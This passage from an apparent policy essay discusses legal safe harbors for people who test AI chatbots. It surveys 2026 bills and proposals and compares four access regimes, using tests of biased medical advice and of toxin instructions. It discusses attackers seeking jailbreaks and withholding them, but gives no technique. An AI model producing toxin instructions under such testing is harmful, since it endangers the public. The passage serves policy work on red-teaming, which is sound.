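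Klyman and colleagues also reported that several companies had said they wouldn't change their policies until the government made them. Stanford HAI's brief says policymakers should mandate safe harbors if companies don't adopt them. OpenAI widened its safe harbor without a law, but current promises are narrowly worded, which suggests that Klyman and colleagues were mostly right.

Their memo also makes a more modest proposal, to extend a Defense Department bug bounty to unsafe behavior. Congress had already told the department to create the bounty for the AI models it was adopting, but only for security flaws. The department is a customer, so it has less reason than the developer to mind an embarrassing result.

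The federal AI bills of 2026 mainly set duties for developers. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, which Obernolte and Trahan (2026) circulated as a draft in June, would make large developers address and disclose catastrophic risks. It would also bar states for three years from regulating the development of AI models, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. A state law that protected testers might survive, because testing a finished model isn't developing one, but a company could dispute that. Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026) describes other bills that would require kill switches and incident reports.

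Some of these proposals use the phrase "good faith", but they apply it to companies. One incident-reporting bill encourages "good-faith reporting", which, according to Capitol Releases, lets a developer file an incomplete report and add to it later. An amendment submitted to the House Rules Committee (2026) in June would protect companies from antitrust claims if they exchange information about AI security risks in good faith. That could help testers indirectly, because a developer could pass a jailbreak report to its competitors with less legal worry. The amendment also suggests that lawmakers are willing to base legal protection on purpose, at least for companies.

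State bills could make things slightly worse for testers. A Michigan bill would require large developers to treat a cyberattack "assisted by a foundation model" as a critical risk, according to *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research*. The bill puts no duty on researchers, but a developer planning for such an attack has a reason to block more security requests, including those from honest researchers.

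Congress may get another chance, because the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) announced an outline on November 19, and an outline is easier to amend than a finished bill. But some recent American proposals aim to improve vetting rather than replace it. The Federation of American Scientists, which published Klyman and colleagues' memo, released one in September 2026 for a clearinghouse that would accredit AI evaluators and assign auditors to audits. Another, in October, recommended published criteria for choosing the government's "trusted partners" on frontier AI. Both might make access fairer for organizations but would do little for a hobbyist who uses an alias.

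### Four people, four arrangements

Suppose someone wants to run two tests on a chatbot. One checks whether it gives worse medical advice to Black patients, and the other checks whether it will explain how to make a toxin. Under open access, the company lets anyone test anything and bans nobody for it. Under conduct-based protection, it can suspend a suspicious account but must restore it if the tester followed the rules. Under a tiered system, the tester must be vetted only for the toxin test, and under full vetting, for both tests.

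| | Open access | Conduct-based protection | Tiers | Full vetting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Doctoral student | Runs both tests now | Runs both, perhaps with an interruption | Medical test now, toxin test if approved | Waits for approval, and may get it |
| Pseudonymous hobbyist | Runs both under her alias | Runs both, but may have to give her name in a dispute | Medical test only, unless she gives her name | Neither, unless she gives her name |
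| Security firm | Runs both, though clients may want written permission | Runs both and keeps records to prove good faith | Runs both after one check | Runs both after one check |
| Attacker posing as a researcher | Tries for the toxin recipe, with no risk of a ban | Tries until the company suspends him, then has to defend his conduct | Must pass the check or break the rules | Must pass the check or break the rules |

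The firm does fine in every case. It may prefer full vetting, which keeps out cheaper competitors, so companies and lawmakers should be a little wary when established firms recommend it. The student mostly loses time, which matters if her thesis is due. The hobbyist has by far the most at stake, because full vetting shuts her out of both tests.

The attacker doesn't care about the medical test, so vetting people for it would burden honest testers and protect nobody. Vetting for the toxin test does hinder him, but less than it appears from the table, since he can still try from an ordinary account. Vetting can, however, deny him any extra access that approved testers get, such as a version with weaker safeguards.

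A company can combine conduct-based protection with tiers by judging ordinary cases on conduct and requiring vetting only for toxin tests. But an unvetted hobbyist might break the rules, run the toxin test and find a working jailbreak. If she expects a ban for reporting it, she may keep quiet or post it online. The company could forbid the test but promise not to punish anyone for reporting the result, provided they stop there and keep it confidential. Attackers would gain little from this promise, because reporting a jailbreak helps the company block it. An attacker could still report one jailbreak and keep a better one for himself, so the promise should cover only what he reports.
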